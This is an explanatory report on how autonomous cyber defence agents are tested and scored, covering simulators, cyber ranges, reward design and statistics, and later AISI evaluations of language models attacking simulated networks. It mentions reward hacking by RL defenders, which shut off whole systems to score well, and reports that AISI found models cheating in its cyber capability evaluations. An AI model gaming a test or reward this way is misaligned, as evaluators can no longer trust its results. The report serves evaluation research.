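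The method saves less time than it seems to, because researchers have to collect the log first. If each step took ten seconds, collecting 157,000 steps would take 18 days. The method is worthwhile when researchers reuse the log for many experiments. They need a new log for each new network, since the simulator has no data about actions that nobody tried. The agents' success shows that the simulator reproduced this emulator well enough for an attacker, but Li and colleagues did not test the agents on a different network.

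The log also included virtual machine crashes. These rare failures occurred more often in the simulator than in the emulator, which made the simulator scores erratic. Li and colleagues therefore advise testing agents in the emulator as well.

### Britain's ARCD programme

The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), which Dstl funded for four years until March 2025, tried a similar move with defenders. Several companies trained defenders in the PrimAITE simulator, and QinetiQ then tested the best one in a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes PalisAIDE as a full virtualised cyber range that runs on a commercial cloud and models a military scenario.

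QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* explains that the evaluators measured whether the network's users could still achieve their military objectives, first without an attack or a defender, then during attacks, and then with the defender trying to restore the network. They also ran the defender when there was no attack, to see whether it did any harm. This matters because most networks are not under attack most of the time, so a defender that reacts to false alarms could do more damage than the attackers.

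The move to PalisAIDE revealed differences in how the two environments were configured. QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust, but its account gives no scores to show how large the performance gap was. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success after a significant engineering effort. QinetiQ did not train the agents, but it developed both environments, so this was not a fully independent check of how realistic the environments were.

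Other ARCD projects came closer to real equipment. According to Frazer-Nash, one team was working with Dstl to put its defenders on a stand-in for the system that controls machinery on Royal Navy ships. Another team installed a defender on a drone system, and the first field trials showed that the defender and the drone system could work together. The trials are evidence that the defender's commands reach the equipment, but not that those commands stop attacks.

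### Testing on a digital twin

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular system. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, used twins both to build simulators and to test the defenders trained in them. The method has six steps before any real use:

1. Specify the target system, including its machines, software and connections.
2. Build the twin, which runs the same software on virtual machines or containers.
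3. Run attacks on the twin and record what the monitoring tools report.
4. Estimate a statistical model from these records.
5. Train a defender in a simulator based on that model.
6. Test the defender on the twin, and collect more data if it does badly.

Hammar tried this on four tasks: blocking suspicious traffic, moving servers between network zones, recovering compromised servers, and changing how many copies of a service run. The largest twin had 64 containers. The defenders scored only slightly worse on the twins than in the simulators. Overall, they did much better than fixed rules, such as rebuilding a server after every alert of medium priority or higher.

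The gap is small partly because the simulator's statistics come from the same twin that Hammar used for the test. For the traffic-blocking task, the paper's supplement, *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), reports 21,000 samples of 30 seconds each, or about a week of alerts and login attempts. The result shows that the statistical model fits the twin, but not whether the twin fits a working network. For safety and operational reasons, Hammar did not test the defenders on a production network.

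Hammar also calculated how much harm an inaccurate model could do. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, and $\beta$ the largest reward or penalty in one step. For any policy, the average returns in the simulator and the target system then differ by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose a simulator gives an exploit an 80.5% chance of success when the true chance is 80%. The probabilities of success and failure are each wrong by 0.005, so $\alpha = 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$, the limit is 99. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, returns can range from −100 to 0, so this guarantee excludes almost no possible error.

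In practice, the damage was much smaller. Hammar trained defenders in simulators with the wrong probability of an attack and then tested them on the twin. The simulators' predictions of the score were noticeably wrong, but the defenders performed almost as well as before. A wrong probability hurts a defender only if it changes which action is best. For example, if isolating a machine loses 2 points and leaving it compromised loses 10, isolation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a compromise is above 20%. A simulator that uses 50% instead of 64% leads to the same decision. However, Hammar varied only one number in one task, and leaving out a whole type of user or attack could matter much more.

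Du and Kiekintveld avoided a hand-built simulator by training a defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines. The agent learned its own model of the network and practised mostly inside that model. After three days of training on one graphics processor, it lost about half as many points as defenders trained with two standard learning methods on the same computing budget. Each step on the network takes five seconds, so an agent working on one copy of it could take at most about 52,000 steps in three days. Du and Kiekintveld call the emulated network an "operational network" but explain that they don't mean one with real users and attackers. Their method removes the gap between simulator and emulator, but results may still not carry over from the emulator to a company network.

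### Networks that change

Companies constantly add and remove machines, but many agents can handle only one layout. A neural network built for the 52 inputs of CAGE 2, for example, can't accept the 56 inputs needed when a fourteenth machine is added. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reviews earlier studies that both trained and tested defenders on realistic networks, and finds that all of them assumed a fixed layout and used fewer than ten machines.

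The Swedish team behind that review instead represented the network as a graph, as the CAGE 4 entry KEEP does. When the team removed machines at random from a list of three before a test, the scores did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence that the defenders can cope with new networks, since most of the network stayed the same and one of the two attackers ignored those three machines. Frazer-Nash (2024) describes another environment, CAESAR, which tests defenders on layouts that were not in their training and carries out the defenders' actions through a commercial security product.

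### The Swedish experiment

The main experiment by the Swedish team, from KTH and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, is the most detailed test so far of defenders that moved from a simulator to a range. Its 37 virtual machines ran Windows and Linux and formed the network of a fictional organisation that tracks aircraft maintenance, spare parts and salaries. Scripted employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a scripted administrator occasionally logged on to other machines.

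An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. Its "guided" form kept to the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "exploratory" form chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available.

The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds and could either shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. It could not undo either action. An outside organisation had rated each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability from 1 to 5. At every step, the defender lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine that the attacker controlled and the availability rating of each machine that the defender had shut down. The penalty for blocking a machine's traffic was half the penalty for shutting the machine down.

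The researchers compared four automated defenders:

- The first learned agent trained for two million steps in a simulator with perfectly accurate alerts.
- The second learned agent trained in the same way, except that each type of attack step had a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of going unnoticed.
- A hand-written rule responded to every alert on the machine concerned.
- The last defender did nothing.

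They ran 134 episodes with these defenders. Five people with experience analysing logs also did the task, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. The table shows the average results with scripted employees present. "Damage prevented" is how much less damage the attacker did than when nobody defended the network.

| Defender | Exploratory: damage prevented | Exploratory: cost of defence | Exploratory: return | Guided: damage prevented | Guided: cost of defence | Guided: return |
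|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,069 | 1,069 | −2,875 | 742 | 815 | −2,956 |
| Learned, with false alarms in training | 7,843 | 5,565 | −8,597 | 1,228 | 4,157 | −5,812 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | −10,875 | 0 | 0 | −2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 8,825 | 10,107 | −12,157 | 1,404 | 8,046 | −9,525 |
| Learned, with accurate alerts in training | 9,060 | 12,456 | −14,270 | 1,448 | 11,770 | −13,205 |

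All the active defenders stopped most of the damage from the exploratory attacker, but their costs differed widely. The human defenders prevented about as much damage as the most aggressive agent at less than a tenth of the cost.

Doing nothing beat every automated defender against the guided attacker, with or without the scripted employees. Human defenders roughly tied with doing nothing. This attacker broke into few valuable machines and caused only about 2,900 points of damage in total, so a defender had to be very precise to prevent more points of damage than it used. The better learned agent used 4,157 points to prevent 1,228 points of damage.

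Against the exploratory attacker, the better agent's advantage over doing nothing is also uncertain. Its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745. Each automated defender played about 30 episodes, split between two attackers and between runs with and without employees, so the agent's average return here probably comes from seven or eight episodes. That implies a standard error of about 1,700 points, while the advantage was only about 2,300. The agent's lead over the hand-written rule against the guided attacker is much clearer.

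### What false alarms did

The scripted employees caused much of the loss in performance by setting off false alarms. To measure how often this happened, the researchers ran the network without an attacker or defender. On average, each type of attack step appeared falsely in 1.7% of time steps without employees and 3.3% with them. A two-hour episode has 240 time steps, so with employees the defender would see about eight false signs of each type of attack step, compared with the 2.4 that the better agent saw in training.

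Because the defender couldn't undo its actions, a single mistake could lose it many points. The file server had an availability rating of 4, so shutting it down ten minutes into an episode would lose 4 points in each of the remaining 220 steps, or 880 points. The people lost about that many in their entire defence.

With employees present, the cost of defending against the guided attacker roughly doubled for the hand-written rule and for the agent trained on accurate alerts. The cost rose from 1,541 to 4,157 for the agent trained with false alarms. The attacker also did more damage against the first two defenders, perhaps because it had more time while they dealt with false alarms. The employees made less difference when the attacker was exploratory, because its scanning already set off many similar alerts.

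Training with false alarms helped a great deal. The agent trained only on accurate alerts came last against both attackers, whether or not employees were present. It had learned to trust every alert, and acted on alerts from neighbouring machines too. The agent trained with false alarms learned to wait more often, doing nothing in 94% of steps compared with 85%. The simulator's unrealistic assumption that alerts are always accurate therefore accounted for more than half of the first agent's losses against the guided attacker with employees present.

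The comparison with people needs some caution, as only five took part. They may also have done better partly because they had better information. They could read the original alerts on a dashboard, while the agents received a short list of attack steps that software had translated from the alerts. To miss as few attacks as possible, the researchers designed this translation to treat most of the alerts they had seen as signs of an attack, whatever the cause.

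### Setting a simulator from real records

The Swedish researchers could measure the false-alarm rate because they had access to the range. Someone building a simulator of a company network needs the same kind of figure from the company, and without it has to guess. The same is true of the users and the attackers:

| What the designer must set | How existing environments set it | What a firm's records could provide |
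|---|---|---|
| False alarms | A 1% rate in the Swedish simulator; a week of alerts from the twin in CSLE | How often each type of alert occurs on a normal day |
| Users | Scripted schedules in the Swedish range; random arrivals in CSLE | When people log on, and which machines they use |
| Connections | CSLE's default delays and losses, which cite measurements from 1997 and 2002 | Current delays and losses |
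| Attackers | Lore's two settings; fixed lists of attacks in CSLE | The order and timing of steps in past intrusions |

The frequency of attacks is especially easy to get wrong. In the CSLE supplement, the chance that an intrusion starts in any 30-second step is 1%, so one begins after 50 minutes on average. Suppose a firm suffers one intrusion a year, or about one per million steps, and its defender sees a burst of alerts that is 20 times as likely during an intrusion as at other times. The chance that an intrusion has just begun is 17% using the simulator's figure but 0.002% using the firm's. A defender that isolates machines whenever the chance exceeds 10% would therefore isolate them if it relied on the simulator's figure, which would be a mistake at this firm. Hammar's finding that small errors do little harm doesn't cover an error this large.

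Some of these figures would be fairly easy for a firm to supply. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3.3% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 14,000 independent observations, or roughly five days of 30-second steps on one machine. The firm could publish the rate without releasing individual records, and could add noise to protect privacy. But rates alone would not be enough to simulate users realistically, because false alarms often come in bursts, and an agent trained in a simulator that spread them evenly over the day would learn the wrong pattern.

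Attackers' behaviour is much harder to measure. If each firm has one serious intrusion a year, a designer who wants 100 examples from a single year needs records from 100 firms. Firms are also most reluctant to release these records. Pooling data would therefore help more with simulated attackers than with false alarms, which a firm can measure on its own network.

When the true value is unknown, designers can vary it during training. The Swedish team varied attackers, starting points and layouts, and QinetiQ recommends more variety. An agent trained on false-alarm rates between 1% and 10% should cope better with a rate of 3.3% than one trained only on accurate alerts. But the designer still has to choose the range, and an agent trained on a wide range may do worse on a particular network than one trained for that network.

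### The objection that the test range is invented too

A sceptic could argue that tests on ranges leave the same doubt about whether results carry over to real networks. The Swedish employees followed scripts, the attacker was a program, and the organisation didn't exist. The agents looked worse than they would in a real company if the scripts produced too many suspicious events, and better if real employees behave more strangely than the scripts. Either way, the score of −8,597 comes from one fictional organisation's network and is weak evidence of how the agents would do on any other.

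The objection is right about the scores, but a range can still expose false assumptions, because real software doesn't follow the designer's rules. The Swedish researchers list several examples:

- Some commands to shut down or block machines failed because the monitoring system's queues were full, although the agents assumed that every command worked.
- The first version of the blocking command also stopped the machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.
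- The scripted employees switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the researchers removed this ability.
- By mistake, the machine where the attack started had no monitoring software. The defender could therefore never expel the attacker completely, as it could in the simulator.

A simulator would not have revealed any of these problems unless its designer had anticipated them. Several could easily occur in a company, where queues also fill up and people restart computers that have stopped working.

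Failed attacks on a range also need checking. At one point, Lore malfunctioned and hardly attacked anything, and the researchers at first credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when the defender that does nothing did just as well. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacker was working.

A cyber range is therefore more useful for rejecting defensive agents than for approving them. An agent that shuts down half of a quiet test network because of false alarms is not ready for a busier one. An agent that does well on a range has passed a harder test than a simulator provides, but its behaviour around real employees is still unknown.

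A firm could learn more by connecting the agent to its live alerts and recording the actions it chooses without carrying them out. Over a few weeks, this trial would show how often the agent would have interrupted legitimate users' work. It would not show whether the agent could stop an intruder, because the agent's choices would have no effect and the firm might not be attacked during the trial. The firm would still need a range to test that, but the trial's records would help make the range's simulated users and false alarms more realistic.

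## How to score a defending agent

A defender's return covers only what the designer put into the reward function, so it can miss damage to anything left out. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a version of CAGE 2 with three extra servers that they deliberately left out of the reward. The defender trained on this reward alone earned the highest return of all those compared, by protecting the operational server. The extra servers suffered about as much damage as they did under a passive program that only watched the network. The return did not reflect this damage, but because the omission was deliberate, the experiment can't show how often real designs leave something out.

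### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and reward hacking

A dense reward, such as the one in CAGE 2, gives the agent points or penalties at most steps, usually for a mixture of network conditions and actions. A sparse reward gives them in only a few situations, such as −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 0 otherwise. Agents tend to learn faster from dense rewards because they get feedback even when they play badly, but the designer has to decide how much each event should count relative to the others. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes giving this job to a language model, which was asked for reward tables that would make a defender more proactive.

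Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward without defending the network. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) gives an example in which a defender rewarded only for keeping the attacker away from certain targets could shut off access to the entire system at once. Designers therefore penalize defensive actions. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the permanent foothold in CAGE 2 is also meant to prevent trivial strategies. But designers must choose the size of each new penalty, and that choice can determine which policy scores highest.

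Suppose an intruder breaks into a file server in step 1 of a 100-step episode and needs three steps to get back in each time the defender restores it. The defender loses 1 point for every step that ends with the server compromised, plus a penalty for each restoration.

| Policy | Steps compromised | Restorations | Return if a restoration costs 1 | Return if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores after each break-in | 25 | 25 | −50 | −150 |
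| Never restores | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Restores in every step after the first | 1 | 99 | −100 | −496 |

Raising the penalty for a restoration from 1 point to 5 reverses the ranking of the first two policies, although the attacker and the network behave the same. A restoration after a break-in gives three clean steps, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 3 points. With the 5-point penalty, an agent that learns well will leave the intruder in control of the server.

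CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for restoring a user machine and 0.1 points for each step the attacker controls one. A defending agent therefore has reason to restore a user machine only if doing so keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps, unless the agent also learns that the attacker reaches the servers through user machines.

### An experiment with simpler rewards

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether defenders do better with fewer such rewards and penalties. They used MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2, and Yawning Titan, with networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines connected in a chain. In Yawning Titan, the attacker acted in 90% of steps and its attacks always succeeded. For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, they trained 25 agents and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

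Returns from different reward functions aren't comparable, so researchers have counted compromised machines instead. The count includes machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which an ordinary end-of-step reward misses. If three machines were compromised during a step and two of them were still compromised at the end, the score for that step is 3.

| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Average score, Yawning Titan | Average score, MiniCAGE |
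|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all are | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Complex dense | The same, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The Yawning Titan scores are averages over all sizes and turn orders, with decoys available. In MiniCAGE, the positive reward also required that the attacker still be in the user subnet. The negative reward penalised disruption of the operational server, and the complex reward was the one used in CAGE 2.

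Agents trained with the dense negative reward did much worse than those trained with a positive sparse reward, even though the dense reward penalises almost exactly what the score counts. This suggests that the sparse reward made learning easier, as well as setting a suitable goal. It works partly because each episode starts with a clean network, so the agent receives the reward immediately. With the purely negative reward, penalties become rarer as the agent improves, leaving it less to learn from.

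However, the score does not include the cost of defending. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents with either of the positive sparse rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps. Bates and colleagues correctly call this optimal by their measure, but a firm would not want it. Agents with the complex dense reward were hardly better, restoring a machine in 81 of the 100 steps.

In MiniCAGE, the advantage is small and the confidence intervals just overlap. The two kinds of agent behaved very differently, as these averages per episode show:

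| | Sparse positive reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of user machines | 63 | 16 |
| Restorations of enterprise machines | 3 | 57 |
| Attacker's administrator access, user machines | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Attacker's administrator access, enterprise machines | 1.3 | 21.8 |
| Attacker's administrator access, operational server | 0.33 | 8.1 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

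The sparse agents mostly confined the attacker to the least important machines, and they used fewer restorations overall even though their reward didn't penalize them for restoring. Bates and colleagues suspect that the penalty for restorations steers the standard agents away from user machines. But the sparse agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. In their worst 5% of cases, they averaged 3.1 compromised machines, compared with 2.0 for the standard agents. A factory that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the standard agent. Even on CAGE 2's own reward, the ranking depends on whether one compares means, which favor the standard agents, or medians, which favor the sparse ones.

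### What two leading CAGE 2 agents did

Agents with similar returns can also behave differently. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) replayed two leading CAGE 2 entries, Cardiff's and Mindrake's, for 9,000 episodes each and recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action. Cardiff won narrowly in every test with an active attacker. Mindrake relied mainly on decoys, while about 56% of Cardiff's actions were attempts to remove the attacker from a machine.

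Fewer than one in 200 of those removals could have worked. Only 0.26% of Cardiff's actions were removals on a machine where the attacker had ordinary user access, the kind a removal can end. CAGE 2 doesn't penalize removals, so the wasted ones didn't affect the return. On a real network, stopping programs on healthy machines all day would interrupt people's work.

Between 65% and 70% of both agents' restorations were on machines where the attacker had only user access. Claypoole and colleagues point out that a removal would have worked just as well without losing a point. But the agents didn't know what access the attacker had, and a removal fails if the attacker gains administrator rights in the same step, so some of these restorations may have been sensible precautions.

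The agents usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps, and decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker administrator rights directly. The scripted attackers also helped the agents by wasting moves, as about 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain administrator rights were on machines where they already had them.

### Measures for an operator

Hicks and colleagues recommend measuring what happens on the network as well as the return. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. For the three policies in the file server example, the measures an operator would care about look like this, assuming that each restoration takes the server offline for one step:

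| Measure | Restores after each break-in | Never restores | Restores in every step after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps compromised | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Time to contain a break-in | 1 step | Never contained | 1 step |
| Steps of service lost to restoration | 25 | 0 | 99 |
| Restorations of a clean server | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Return at a cost of 1 | −50 | −100 | −100 |

The last two policies have the same return, but one gives the server to the intruder and the other makes it useless to everyone.

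*Machines compromised* should be broken down by type, since a total hides the difference between a laptop and the operational server.

*Time to contain* is the time from the break-in to the attacker's removal. An average over contained intrusions is misleading if some were never contained. A defender that clears nine intrusions in two steps each and misses the tenth still averages two steps, so the share of intrusions it missed has to appear next to the average.

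*Service lost* should depend on who was using the machine, as Claypoole and colleagues argue, but CAGE 2 gives every restoration the same penalty. CAGE 4 penalises users' lost work, but it also deducts a point for each restoration, a penalty missing from its published reward tables. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty makes up 41% of the points the defender KEEP lost. It also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and its rival H-MARL on the same episodes, so most of that gap comes from how often each one restores machines.

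*False interventions* are actions against machines that had nothing wrong with them. The tester must state whether "wrong" refers to the true state or to the evidence the defender had at the time, because the choice changes how the same restorations are scored. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6% of its restorations were correct, compared with 65.2% for a hand-written rule that Rice and colleagues tested. The rule nevertheless scored 333 points lower when it didn't wait for busy agents, almost entirely because of penalties for restorations.

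### The defender that does nothing

A return is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for doing nothing. In CAGE 4, that score is −6,593. KEEP's −191 and H-MARL's −131 are both far better, and the gap between them is less than 1% of the gap between doing nothing and a score of zero. In the Swedish range, doing nothing beat every automated defender against one attacker. Without that baseline, the results table would have shown only that one learned agent scored well ahead of a hand-written rule.

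The baseline can also show that a simple rule is weak, in which case beating the rule is not much of an achievement. In *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the attacker averaged 964 successful impacts per episode against a passive monitor and 837 against a simple rule that restores machines. A standard learned agent reduced the average to 99, and a learned agent with decoys and a restricted choice of actions reduced it to 2.

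Even a perfect score can be poor evidence of an agent's skill. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a score of 0 in CAGE 2 as a perfect defence, but a program that never acts also scores 0 against the attacker that sleeps.

### Training runs, seeds and unfamiliar networks

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. In training, it determines the agent's initial settings and which actions it happens to try, so the same method can produce a good agent with one seed and a poor one with another. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with three seeds, using a partly corrected version of its training program. The resulting agents' average scores ranged from −317 to −190.

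Testing one agent for longer doesn't solve this problem. If returns vary with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ between training runs and $\sigma_e$ between episodes of one agent, then the average over $N$ runs with $M$ episodes each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NM}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 40 and $\sigma_e$ is 60. Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 40 points, while testing 20 agents for 50 episodes each gives about 9. Both use 1,000 test episodes, but the second needs 20 times as much training.

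A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true average. In this example, it extends about 19 points on either side of the average with 20 runs, and about 50 with five runs of 200 episodes. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) recommend at least five runs and preferably 20 or 50. Five would be too few to separate most of the leading defenders. An operator also needs to know how bad the worst runs were, because they will install only one agent.

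Running more seeds does not measure how an agent performs on other networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* uses the term singleton testing for testing an agent on the problem it trained on. Such a test can confirm that the agent learned that problem, but even small changes to the problem can ruin its performance. In MiniCAGE, McFadden and colleagues found that agents trained against the direct attacker lost 19 points against that attacker and 104 against the one that sweeps each subnet. Agents trained to move first lost 17 points when they moved first and 73 when the attacker did.

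To test whether an agent can defend networks it hasn't trained on, a researcher can generate many layouts, train on some and test on the rest. Testing on only a few unfamiliar networks limits the conclusion, however many episodes the agent plays on each. Mujtaba and colleagues tested their methods on networks of 16 to 61 machines and against unfamiliar attackers, but they trained separate agents for each size. Their results suggest that the methods work at several sizes, but don't show that one agent can move between networks. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP finished 70 points better when it trained on fresh layouts instead of a single one. However, they made this comparison with only one seed, and changing the seed alone had produced a spread of 127 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

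### How common the faults are

McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 faults. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and then settled their disagreements.

| Fault | Fully present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 42% | 29% | 71% |
| Training settings not reported | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 58% | 9% | 67% |
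| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 30% | 30% | 61% |
| Decision problem not fully specified | 6% | 53% | 59% |
| Changing attackers or networks ignored | 35% | 20% | 55% |
| Gains may come from the environment's design, not the policy | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| No good reason given for using reinforcement learning | 12% | 32% | 44% |
| Environment too simple | 18% | 23% | 41% |
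| Decision problem doesn't match the security task | 26% | 9% | 35% |
| Assumptions that can't hold in real use | 15% | 14% | 29% |

Every paper had at least two of these faults, and the average was 5.8. The sample favoured leading venues and highly cited work, so less prominent papers may well be worse. Only seven of the 66 papers were about autonomous network defence, and the rest covered subjects such as malware and web security, so the percentages may not apply closely to defenders. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis worked on both the review and the reward study, so the two are not independent.

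### Whether one number can express what a firm values

The strongest objection to these scores is that no single number can represent what an organisation wants. A reward function has to set how bad an hour without email is relative to a stolen salary file. The finance director and the head of security may disagree about this, and both may change their minds during an attack. Careful statistics would make the score more precise, but would not make it a measure of what the organisation wants.

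If one defender is better on every measure, reporting the measures separately avoids having to weigh them against each other. Usually, though, one defender loses less data and another keeps more services running, so someone has to decide how to weigh data loss against downtime.

Stating the weights lets readers examine that choice. Mujtaba and colleagues give confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and integrity and availability 0.2 each. Suppose defender A loses 10 points of confidentiality, 20 of integrity and 50 of availability, while defender B loses 30, 20 and 10. With those weights, A's total loss is 20 and B's is 24, so A is better. With equal weights, A's loss is about 27 and B's is 20, so B is better. If integrity stays at 0.2, A is better whenever the weight on confidentiality is above 0.53. A firm that can't settle on an exact weight may still be sure whether it should be above or below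 0.53.

Mujtaba and colleagues also let the operator change priorities without retraining, by mixing the trained policy with one that favours chosen servers:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priorities}}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ protected those servers better and lowered the return. This deals with priorities that change, but the operator still has to choose $\alpha$.

A limit on lost service may be easier to agree on than a price for it. A firm could require that the payroll server lose no more than ten minutes of service a month, then choose the defender that best limits intrusions while meeting that requirement. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes a strict version for training, in which a defender that breaks its availability constraint loses the game and receives a large penalty. But a ten-minute limit ignores any loss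 below ten minutes and rules out a defender for any loss above it. An attacker who knew the limit could also try to use up the allowance by setting off false alarms.

The objection therefore holds against publishing only the return. It is weaker against training on a single number, because the agents can be judged afterwards by other measures, as Bates and colleagues did. A firm cannot avoid the trade-off, since choosing one defender over another means accepting some exchange rate, even if nobody wrote it down.

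## Cyber ranges for testing attacking agents

An attacking agent is easier to score than a defender, because it either reaches its target or it doesn't. The attackers in the CAGE challenges are scripts, and the ones that researchers trained in CybORG and CyGIL are small neural networks built only to attack. Evaluators now also test general-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT.

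### How a language model takes the test

Unlike a small agent in a gym, a language model is already trained when the test begins. The testers give it a goal in words and access to a computer on the range. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the output. The model receives no rewards, and its parameters don't change during the test.

| | Small agent in a gym | Language model on a cyber range |
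|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Trains on the same network or similar ones | Arrives trained, normally without having seen the range |
| Actions | Picks from a fixed list | Types commands, runs real tools and writes its own programs |
| Observations | A row of numbers | The text that the tools print |
| Limit on a run | Number of steps | Number of tokens |
| Score | Sum of rewards | Steps of the attack completed, or whether it reached the goal |
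| Number of test runs | Often 1,000 or more | Often about ten |

A high score in CAGE 2 may show only that an agent has learned how to operate in that one network. A language model that breaks into an unfamiliar range must be using more general skills, unless its training data included a description of the range. But a run on a range can last many hours, so testers can do only a few, and the results are much less precise than an average over 1,000 episodes.

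The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has published the longest series of such tests. Its earlier tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges in April 2026, while no model could solve any of them before April 2025. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved every challenge that takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the challenges had become too easy to measure the best models.

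They also test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder must carry out many steps in a row on several machines. On a range with a planned route, the designers can divide the attack into steps and count how many the model completes. In the invented intrusion, finding the file server, getting the administrator's password and logging on with it could be three steps.

Counting steps gives some credit for a partial attack, but the steps aren't equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of 32 isn't necessarily half as capable as one that completes them all. The count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Testers also have to check whether the model completed the steps by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

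### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and its attack has seven steps.

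| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps | Cost or limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | About $85 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | | 100 million tokens |
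| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None | | 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | | 100 million tokens |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, and the average across all ten was 22, so the other seven averaged about 18. The failed runs usually went further than a typical run by Opus 4.6.

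A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the number of complete attacks. If a model has the same chance $s$ of getting through each step, its chance of completing all 32 is $s^{32}$. For a 30% chance of completing the attack, $s$ must be about 96.3%, and for a 60% chance, about 98.4%. The calculation is rough because real steps differ in difficulty, but it shows how a slightly better version of a model could double its score.

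Ten runs per version are too few to establish that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the older version, which succeeded three times, and 26% to 88% for the newer one, which succeeded six times. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would still come out ahead by three or more about 18% of the time by chance. Only the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which also suggests that it is better.

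The April failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence of how well the model can attack industrial equipment because, according to AISI, the model got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers and never reached the rest. A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

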